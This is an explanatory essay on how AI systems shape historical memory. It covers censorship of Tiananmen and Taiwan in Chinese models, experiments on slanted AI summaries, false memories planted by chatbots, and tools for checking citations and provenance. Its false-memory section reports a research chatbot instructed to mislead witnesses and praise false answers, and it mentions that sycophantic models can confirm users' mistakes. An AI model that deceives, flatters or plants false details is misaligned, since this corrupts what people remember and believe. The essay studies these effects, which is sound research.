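In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of people in Beijing, and possibly thousands, while suppressing the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek's R1 model was asked to discuss the square's historical significance, it said it could not. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it gave the Chinese government's line that Taiwan has always been part of China. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it left that part empty both times, which suggests that training had given it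 a fixed response to such questions.

Chinese law helps explain this behaviour. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content, which require companies to filter what they publish and penalise those that don't. It adds that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's output. Someone using one of those models in Brazil may therefore get an answer shaped by Chinese law without knowing of any connection to DeepSeek.

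Newer models show the same pattern, with one exception. Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 well-founded statements that China's government dislikes, including one about the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. They compared the results with those for 50 uncontroversial statements:

| Model | Uncontroversial statements | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
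| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

The percentages are the share of answers that stated the claim without weakening it. GLM 5.2 is also Chinese, so the law doesn't lead to the same result in every model. Kimi K3's company used its own filter, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. The test doesn't report Tiananmen separately. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 18 points also shows that some models are simply more careful with accusations.

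Even so, the evidence here is stronger than for the other attempts to control what models say about the past. Different researchers found the behaviour in different years, it matches one government's interests, and published rules require it.

Western models also refuse questions and leave things out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia by asking about political figures in six languages. Models from all three refused or omitted information, mostly in ways suited to the audience in the provider's own country. A company may keep its model from discussing a living politician because it fears a lawsuit or an election controversy. That differs from a state hiding its own killings, but a user who gets a refusal usually can't tell which reason applies.

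### Dismissing genuine evidence

Once people know that AI can invent a convincing photograph, anyone can claim that a real one is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage for dishonest people the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Reporters could disprove the claim within hours because thousands of people had been there and other cameras had recorded the crowd.

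The German memorials' letter states that users increasingly question even authentic historical documents, but it gives no figures. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often people reject genuine historical evidence because they think AI made it. Researchers could measure this by showing people real archival photographs and comparing the judgements of those who had just seen AI fakes with those of people who had not.

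Asking a chatbot about a suspect image is not a safe way to check it. Fact-checkers at Full Fact tested chatbots and found them giving false information about AI-generated images. Google objected that the tests used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect how most people use ChatGPT.

Deniers were calling Holocaust photographs fakes long before AI, and the claim failed because the photographs were never the only evidence. German orders and transport lists, confessions at trials, the remains of the camps and thousands of survivors' accounts support one another, and AI-generated images don't weaken them. A less documented crime is easier to dismiss. If the only picture of a village massacre is a print that a soldier's family found in an attic, nobody can compare it with other photographs of the massacre, and the family may not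 be able to show where it has been since the war. Digital signatures can protect new photographs, but they can't fill in the missing record of where an old print has been.

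## Do AI accounts change what people remember and believe?

In experiments, AI accounts change what people remember and believe, though accurate accounts have only a small effect on opinions. People who read ordinary AI summaries of two historical events remembered more facts than people who read Wikipedia, and were about a tenth of a point more liberal afterwards on a five-point scale. When researchers showed people false details in chatbot conversations or edited pictures, they misremembered things they had seen or read minutes earlier. These experiments all tested individuals, mostly within a single session. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI changes what a whole group remembers over years.

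### Opinions after an accurate summary

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether framing can influence readers when the facts are right. Their 1,912 participants roughly matched the US population, and each read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, for courses on the histories of ethnic minorities, which led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

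Some participants read Wikipedia's account of both events. The others read one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions to write from. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

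| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| AI, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| AI, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| AI, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

(The liberal difference is 0.21, not 0.20, because of rounding.) All three differences are statistically significant. The effect size, Cohen's d, takes account of how much people's opinions vary anyway:

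d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of the answers

With an effect size (d) of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the text made no difference. The average would also rise by 0.10 if one reader in ten moved a full point and the rest didn't move.

Shu and colleagues say the default summary shifted readers from a moderate stance towards a "somewhat liberal" one. That makes the change sound larger than it is, because the two scores, 3.47 and 3.57, differ by only 0.1 but fall on either side of 3.5.

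The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, whom it moved by 0.17 points. The default version had no significant effect within any of the three groups. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within each group. The evidence that the default version influenced readers is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

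The comparison also can't show which text was slanted, because the experiment had no group that read nothing and the researchers do not regard Wikipedia or any other source as unbiased. The default summary may have pushed readers to the left, or Wikipedia may have pushed them to the right. Either way, replacing one with the other slightly changed what people thought.

Both events were left-wing protests, but the researchers also had GPT-4o summarise others, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. Its default framing of those was usually liberal too, though the researchers did not test those summaries on readers. They deliberately chose events that few Americans know well. Karell says in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that a famous event such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have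 produced no effect, because people already hold firm views about it. Newer models may also have a different slant from GPT-4o's, or less of one.

### Remembering more facts

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on factual recall. In one, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by labour history specialists at the University of Washington. The other had 1,912 participants, apparently the same people as in the study of opinions, which had the same number of participants and used the same four versions of the same two events. In both experiments, people who read the AI summary answered more factual questions correctly. The effect (d = 0.48) was more than three times the default summary's effect on opinions.

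Half the readers in the larger experiment learned beforehand whether a person or an AI had written the text. This made no significant difference to how much they recalled from the AI summaries, and those who knew they were reading AI text recalled slightly more, if anything. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also recalled more than readers of Wikipedia. Readers can therefore learn the facts well from a slanted account while it influences their opinions.

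The benefit held across levels of income, education and digital skill. It was unclear only for Black participants, and there were just 115 of them. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored better on standard readability measures, which may explain why people remembered more of them.

The experiments favoured the AI in some ways. In the blog post comparison, the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include that information. The Wikipedia comparison was fairer, because the questions covered only facts that appeared in every version, but the researchers had cut the Wikipedia articles to the length of the AI summaries, which may have made the articles harder to follow. The researchers also tested recall immediately after reading.

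The researchers made sure the AI summaries contained the right answers. A clear style that helps people remember a true fact would presumably help them remember an invented one too.

### False memories of things people had seen

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has shown that the wording of a question can change what witnesses remember. In one experiment, people who had watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "smashed". Loftus has since worked with Pat Pataranutaporn and others at the MIT Media Lab on three experiments with AI, each using a different definition of a false memory.

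In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before viewing a second set of images or videos. One group saw the same photographs again, and another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. A third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and a fourth saw videos made from the altered set.

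Participants then answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether a bride had been smiling. A wrong answer about one of the 12 photographs counted as a false memory, while "unsure" did not. People who had seen the originals twice gave wrong answers 18.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% for those who saw the altered photographs and 38.7% for those who saw videos made from them. The video group was also more confident in its errors than the group that saw only the originals, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5.

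The pattern was similar for documentary and archival photographs. All the participants saw a label describing the second set as "AI-enhanced", so the label didn't prevent the effect. But no group saw the pictures without the label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect. The test was also hard, since people had to distinguish between two nearly identical pictures they had seen a few minutes apart.

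In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group took a memory test after a short break. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used GPT-4 to respond to each answer.

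In the memory test, participants rated statements about the video from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Any rating above 4 for a false detail counted as a false memory. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
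| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure means that the average person accepted 1.8 of the five false details, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. The GPT-4 chatbot's effect lasted a week, but the gap between its users and the group without questions shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, because errors nearly doubled in the group without questions. The same-day memory test may have caused some of those errors, because it also mentioned the false details.

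The GPT-4 chatbot misled people because the researchers had instructed it to. It praised participants who accepted a false detail and challenged those who did not. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this answer did not match "the records we have". The participant later reported seeing the tattoo, which did not exist. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, so some may have reported a tattoo they didn't remember because they trusted the police over their own memory.

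The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when its developer wants it to mislead, not what an ordinary chatbot usually does. A sycophantic model might still confirm a user's mistake without being told to mislead.

A chatbot interview can also protect memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses who had given an early account to a chatbot were more accurate in a later interview, and invented fewer details, than witnesses who had given none. They did about as well as witnesses first interviewed by a person. This suggests that the harm comes from planting false details rather than from talking to a machine.

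*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to reading about history. Each of the 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, and the AI was either honest or mixed false points with true ones. The researchers counted a false memory when a participant said that one of five false points had appeared in the original article.

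People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recalled the fewest true points. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

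### From one person to a group

The false-memory experiments mostly concern what Halbwachs called remembering, as opposed to knowing about something, because participants had seen the robbery or the photographs themselves. Nobody alive today remembers the Seattle strike of 1919, so a chatbot can only affect what people know and think about it, which is what the experiments on opinions and recall measured.

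False memories matter more for events people lived through. Someone who attended a peaceful protest might later see a photograph edited to include soldiers and falsely remember soldiers being there. If a misleading chatbot interviewed witnesses, their testimony could become a flawed primary source for later historians.

But a false memory that many people hold separately becomes a collective memory only when they share it as a group and keep it over time. Jahrmann and colleagues, who built the game about Schlick's murder, explicitly chose not to address how language models change their users' collective memory. To study this, researchers would have to follow families, classes or communities for years and record what members tell one another.

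One experiment suggests that people may not pass on everything a chatbot persuades them of. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially increase people's belief as well as reduce it. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the arguments against the theories greatly improved the posts, while the arguments in favour had little effect. If the same is true of false history, it may spread through a group more slowly than its effects on individual belief suggest.

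### Fading, building up and correction

The shift in opinion that Shu and colleagues measured could fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), only 14% of the AI's effect remained when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In a separate test about charity, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These conversations were attempts to persuade, so they are only a rough guide to how long a history summary's influence lasts.

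It could also build up. In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects "modest" but suggests that they "could compound" for frequent users. A simple calculation shows how much depends on frequency. Suppose each slanted summary moves a reader by 0.10 points, and 40% of any shift survives for a month. Someone who reads one such summary a month on the same issue would approach a total shift of

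0.10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17

Someone who reads one AI account a week loses less of the effect between readings. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, about 81% remains after a week, so the total approaches 0.10 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.5 points. That would be a substantial change on a five-point scale.

The calculation assumes that the tenth summary influences readers as much as the first, which is doubtful. Readers may become harder to influence as they form firmer views, as Karell expects for famous events. But repetition also makes a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from the hypothesis that AI could exploit this effect by repeating a claim in different words, which would make readers less likely to notice a coordinated campaign.

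Other sources can correct a false belief. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs. But the researchers supplied those corrections, and a reader at home would have to come across one. Participants whom the AI had talked into a conspiracy theory also trusted AI more than those it had talked out of one, so they may have had less reason to look for a correction.

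Correction is harder still if people forget where a claim came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote sentences, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, those who had used AI were worse at remembering the source of each idea or sentence, especially when the AI had supplied only the idea or only the sentence, and they tended to be overconfident. If people forget the source of historical claims in the same way, they won't know which of their beliefs to doubt when they learn that a chatbot is unreliable.

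### Have textbooks, films and monuments always done this?

Older media have shaped what people believe about the past. Sergei Eisenstein's film *October* (1928) showed a grand storming of the Winter Palace in Petrograd, and many people have pictured the Bolshevik seizure of power that way, although the real event was much smaller. A textbook may influence each reader far more than a chatbot does, since a class can spend a year on it, with a teacher and an exam to reinforce its version.

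The false-memory experiments partly support this objection. The MIT Media Lab calls AI's capacity to distort memory "unprecedented", but in the robbery experiment a written survey with no AI doubled the number of false details that people accepted. In one study from before generative AI, a doctored childhood photograph and three interviews gave half of the participants complete or partial false memories. AI makes such methods cheaper and easier to repeat, but these experiments do not show that each attempt is more effective than one by a skilled interviewer.

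The stronger case for a difference is how the accounts reach people. A textbook serves one school system and covers a limited list of subjects, while a few widely used models answer questions about almost any event, in many languages. People can also come across AI accounts without choosing to use a chatbot. When Karell and colleagues searched Google for the Seattle strike, an AI summary appeared at the top of the results, along with links to Wikipedia and the University of Washington. A slant in one model could therefore affect accounts of thousands of events at once, although readers in different languages may get different versions, as the answers about disputed inventions showed.

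AI accounts also reach people privately, so a slanted answer is less likely than a biased textbook to cause a public dispute. People can ask a chatbot for evidence or a rival view, but this does not always protect them, since the misleading chatbot produced more false memories than the misleading summary.

Unlike a film, which has credits, an AI account has no visible author. Guey and colleagues compare language models to monuments "with no plaque announcing whose memory is being consulted". From an "AI-generated" label, readers learn that software wrote the text, but not which sources or company decisions shaped it.

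None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a textbook, a film or a monument. Researchers could present the same slanted account of a little-known strike as a textbook page, a short documentary and a chatbot's answer, then ask people a year later what happened, where they had learned it and whom they had told.

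## How can an answer be tied to its sources?

Software can guarantee that a quotation matches its source word for word, and the best checkers catch most false references to scholarly articles. It is harder to make sure that a source supports the claim attached to it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the links in research reports by leading models worked, but the linked pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. If a source exists only on paper in an archive, somebody still has to go there and read it to check the claim.

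### Finding passages and citing them

Retrieval software splits documents into short passages, then looks for those that share the question's rarer words. It may also convert the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and pick the passages closest to the question. The model gets only the few best matches. This search can easily miss old documents, because a search for "clothes" may not find the older spelling "cloaths".

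Some systems have the model cite passages as it writes, while others look for a supporting page once the answer is finished. A page found afterwards lets the reader check the claim, but doesn't show where the model got it. Anthropic offers developers a tool that cites during writing. It splits the documents into sentences, and the model's answer points to the ones meant to support each claim. The cited passage may not support the claim, but it is always real, because the software extracts it from the documents, according to Anthropic's technical guide, *Citations*.

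Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations work:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all factual sentences

Suppose a chatbot writes five sentences about the Seattle General Strike and cites four web pages, A to D:

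| Sentence | Citations | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strike began on 6 February 1919. | A | The date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| About 65,000 workers took part, and shipyard workers had been on strike since January. | A, B | A has only the number, B only the shipyard strike | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Strikers ran kitchens that served thousands of meals. | B, C | B describes the kitchens, C is about a strike in Winnipeg | Yes | 1 of 2 |
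| The mayor, Ole Hanson, threatened to declare martial law. | D | Hanson's threats to the strikers, but not martial law | No | 0 of 1 |
| The strike ended on 11 February. | None | | No | None |

Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Both citations in the second sentence count because the two pages cover it together but not separately.

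A system needs to do well on both measures, because it could reach 100% precision by citing a source for one safe fact and nothing else, or raise recall by attaching every page it found to every sentence. Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. The last sentence about Seattle is correct but lowers recall, while a sentence that accurately repeats an unreliable book raises both scores.

Researchers also apply the measures differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to judge citations and counts a citation towards precision if the cited text supports some of the sentence's key points. Page D would probably pass that test, which would raise the Seattle answer's precision to 83%.

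In early 2023, human raters checked the citations of four search chatbots. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those systems are now out of date. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 130 research questions, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the answer. On the last check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

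When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when there are too many to combine. A long list of working links is therefore a poor reason to trust a report. This holds even though the scores may be somewhat too low, because the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences just before it, including some it may not have belonged to.

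### Checking quotations word for word

Readers can more easily check whether a source supports an answer when the answer quotes the passage it relies on. Willison describes a method called "deterministic quoting", in which software copies the quotation from the stored document so that the model cannot alter it.

If the model typed the quotation itself, a program can search for the words in the stored text, ignoring trivial differences such as line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test on court opinions, sets rules for harder cases. An ellipsis lets a quotation skip words but not change them. In "[W]here Congress explicitly enumerates", the brackets show that the writer altered the first word, so the program leaves it out and searches for the rest. If any other part is missing from the opinion, the quotation fails.

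A check like this would have caught Perplexity's "drastic pay reductions", since the union leader had said "savage pay cuts". It would also catch spelling the model had modernised. But a quotation can pass the check and still mislead, as "The governor … ordered the troops to fire" would if the original read "The governor never ordered the troops to fire".

A program can also find the right words and credit them to the wrong person. Lorenzo Valla quoted the Donation of Constantine to attack it, so parts of the forgery appear word for word in his treatise. A program that checked quotations only by searching the treatise would attribute those passages to Valla, although he was arguing against them.

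Looser matching creates another risk. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, checks quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. This tolerates small errors, but if one matching fragment were enough, the search could accept an invented verse because it contained "it came to pass".

Matching can also reject accurate quotations. The stored text may contain scanning errors, or the quotation may be translated. An English quotation from Setsuko's diary, for example, wouldn't match the Japanese text even if the translation were accurate.

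*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models on medical questions, checking separately whether each claim had a citation, whether the quotation was exact, and whether the quoted words were enough to support the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 24.9%, largely because it misquoted its sources. Claude Opus 5 quoted exactly but often left out context that the claim needed. Better models may therefore make mostly errors that word matching can't catch. Displaying the whole paragraph around each quotation would help readers see what was left out, such as a "never".

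### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a model answers from training alone, there are no retrieved passages to check. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built a tool called OLMoTrace that searches a model's training text for phrases that appear in the model's answer. The tool needs access to all of that text, which the institute publishes for its OLMo models. The training text for the OLMo model with 32 billion parameters (weights) contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Other developers could run the tool on their own models, but outsiders can't unless the developer releases the training text.

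Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, without running past the end of a sentence. It can do this quickly because its index arranges the training text alphabetically, starting from every token, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is. Two tokens that each make up 1% of the training text give 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and a rare surname gives a far smaller number. The stretches with the smallest products stay, up to 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
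3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

The process takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the training text. The user could then open the original web page and judge how reliable it was.

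A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The same phrase may appear in thousands of documents, but the user sees only ten of them. The model may also have learned the fact from differently worded texts, which the tool can't find. Researchers could test whether one document mattered by retraining the model without it and seeing whether the answer changed, but that would be far too expensive for a model of this size.

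Rewording can hide the real source too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other elements. In longer extracts, the tool found only short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Retold chronicles would probably be just as hard to trace.

A match also doesn't show that the answer is true, because the training text contains false statements too. A passage from the forged Donation of Constantine would match perfectly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn users not to treat the documents as supporting evidence. The tool is still useful for finding where a phrase has appeared before, which may lead a historian to the page that started a false story.

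### Checking references afterwards

Another group of tools checks the references in a finished text. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name, built from several cooperating models. The first model extracts each reference's title, authors, journal or conference, year and identifier. The system then compares the reference with those it has already verified, and accepts it if the similarity score is above 0.92 out of 1. Otherwise it searches the web, and a model compares the reference with the pages it finds. If the result is still unclear, the system checks Google Scholar, publishers' pages and similar records.

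CiteAudit labels a reference "fake" if any important detail is wrong, with some allowance for differences such as a preprint that later appeared in a journal. It also does so if it can't find the work at all. Shi and colleagues tested it and several rivals on 467 false and 2,889 genuine references, taken mostly from real papers:

| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
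|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |

Shi and colleagues designed both the test and the winning system, so the system might do less well in an independent comparison. Messy formatting seems to cause many of the false alarms. In a separate test with clean bibliography entries, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged no genuine references and GPTZero flagged 17%. EMNLP's organisers, who use GPTZero's software, would have a lot to review by hand if the false-alarm rate were anywhere near 47%.

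When false references are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged references are genuine. If 100 of 10,000 references were false, CiteAudit would catch 95 of them at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 510 genuine references. Only about one in six flagged references would be false.

Simpler checkers follow similar steps. Misra and Udandarao first searched for exact matches on title and first author, which caught about 65% of invented references. Allowing for small differences in wording raised this to about 75%. A small language model then compared each remaining reference with the closest candidates, and about 80% of the references flagged as invented really were. These figures come from a pilot with only about 200 references.

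If a citation refers to a real work but has the wrong details, software can fetch the official record. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their bibliography entries against such records, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision seldom made a correct detail wrong (0.8%), but did so more often (4.8%) when the models searched and revised in a single step.

A failed search is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. All the papers in the same study were real, yet the record service returned a valid entry for only 84% of the versions it looked up, and for 49% in medicine. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) rechecked 75 references that its own software had classed as hallucinated and found that eight were real.

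This problem is worse for history, because scholarly databases mainly cover recent articles with a DOI. Many older books and works from small presses have no DOI, and coverage is often poorer for works in languages other than English. Titles also change between alphabets and languages. Different footnotes may list the same Russian book as *Istoriia Rossii*, *Istoriya Rossii* or *History of Russia*. A program that compares letters would probably match the first two but not the translation. Misra and Udandarao leave multilingual references for later work.

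Archival documents do worst, since no scholarly database lists them. Under CiteAudit's rule, an accurate footnote to a letter in a county archive is "fake". A paper with 60 accurate archival footnotes could therefore look more suspicious than one that cites six invented articles.

A third verdict, "not found", would be fairer. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) used such a category in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, where they checked 17,443 generated references against two large databases. Between 36% and 61% were unresolved, depending on the model and instructions. A closer look at 100 references suggested many of the unresolved ones were invented, but the database search alone could not show which. For archival sources, an editor could ask the author for a photograph of the document.

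### Rewarding a model for declining

A scoring rule that deducts points for wrong answers gives developers a reason to train models to decline to answer when their confidence is low. One way is to ask a model many questions with known answers, several times each, and then train it to reply "I don't know" to those it usually gets wrong. This training may also make it decline questions it could have answered.

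A system with retrieval can withhold individual sentences rather than the whole answer. If software deleted every sentence in the Seattle answer that lacked full support, recall would rise from 60% to 100% and precision from 67% to 80%. But the reader would no longer learn that Hanson threatened martial law or when the strike ended, both of which the answer had right.

Frequently declining to answer isn't enough by itself. In the 2023 test, the search engine NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of questions, while its three rivals answered nearly all of them. Liu, Zhang and Liang did not find that declining more went with better results. Raters tended to find systems with more precise citations less helpful, with a correlation of −0.96, though this compares only four systems. The researchers' explanation is that some systems copied closely from web pages, so the citations supported the text but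 much of the text was irrelevant to the question.

On the AA-Omniscience test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than the more cautious Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more wrong ones. That trade-off may suit a historian who is looking for leads and will check each one, but it would be a poor one for someone writing museum labels. The most useful reply is often partial, for example that the archive holds the governor's letters from 1862 but its catalogue doesn't mention the letter in question.

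### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers restrict what a model can learn. Ranke-4B, a project based at the University of Zurich, is a family of models trained only on text from before a set date. They are named after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past "how it actually was". According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish text from before 1918, the Ranke models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

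Training a model only on text from before a chosen date is meant to prevent hindsight. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth give the example of the Munich Agreement of 1938. A modern model has already learned about the Second World War and the Holocaust, and they argue that no instruction can make it forget them. A model trained only on text from before the agreement can't draw on what happened next, so its answers may better reflect what writers of the time expected.

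Such a model still produces made-up facts, because it generates text in the same way as any other language model and is trained on far less of it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They gave several dated models descriptions of historical events and asked for the year and an explanation. For events before its cutoff, the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and a correct explanation only 6.2% of the time. A larger model, talkie-1930, did so 34.5% of the time. The researchers kept only events that a small modern model could identify, so these were not especially obscure.

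Text from after a model's cutoff date can also leak into its training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, asked talkie-1930, a model whose training text should end in 1930, who was president of the United States in 1936. It correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who did not take office until 1933, so some later text must have leaked in. But the same answer also invented dates, ending his presidency in 1937 instead of 1945 and placing the Agricultural Adjustment Act in 1935 instead of 1933.

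Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to library catalogues. The catalogue date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter, and the model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. On the strict measure, such leaks appeared in at most 0.1% of answers about later events. That figure is only mildly reassuring, because a model that recalls so little from before its cutoff could also have absorbed later facts that don't appear in its answers.

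Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, so its picture of 1913 reflects people whose work was published and collected. A dated model ties its answer to a period but not to any particular document. Historians can use it to suggest what people might have thought, then check those suggestions against letters and newspapers.

### Checking one archival claim

Suppose a chatbot states that a county clerk wrote to the governor on 3 May 1862 and warned that "the people will not sell their corn". It gives a catalogue number in the state archive. A reader could check the claim like this:

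1. Save the answer, because the chatbot may give a different one next time. List each thing to verify: the writer, the recipient, the date, the quoted words and the catalogue number.
2. Find the archive's own website without using the chatbot's link, and search its catalogue for the number.
3. If the number exists, read the description. A real number may belong to something else, such as tax records from the 1890s.
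4. If the number doesn't exist, search for the clerk, the county and the date. Then look at the finding aid, which is the archive's guide to what a collection contains. Archives sometimes renumber their holdings, so an old reference may need translating into a new one.
5. If that fails, write to the archivist. Say that the reference came from a chatbot and list the searches already made, so that staff don't repeat them.
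6. Order the folder or a scan of it. If the catalogue lists only "14 boxes, 1860–1864", ask how the letters are arranged before requesting all of them.
7. Read the whole letter, along with any reply or enclosure. Compare the quotation word for word, and check whose opinion it is, since the clerk may be repeating a rumour in order to deny it.
8. Record the archive, collection, box, folder and date of the search. If the letter didn't turn up, note which boxes were searched and write "not found", not "does not exist".
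9. If it did turn up, ask how it reached the archive, because an exact quotation from a forged letter is no evidence of what the clerk wrote in 1862.

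## How can a record be shown to be authentic?

A record is authentic if it is what it appears to be. A county clerk's letter, for example, is authentic if that clerk wrote it on the date it bears, even if the clerk lied in it. Archivists judge authenticity from the record's history and from the object itself. Digital signatures can add proof that nobody has changed a file since an archive or a camera signed it. Hidden marks can identify much of what the large AI companies' tools produce, but the lack of a mark doesn't show whether AI made a file.

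### What archivists check

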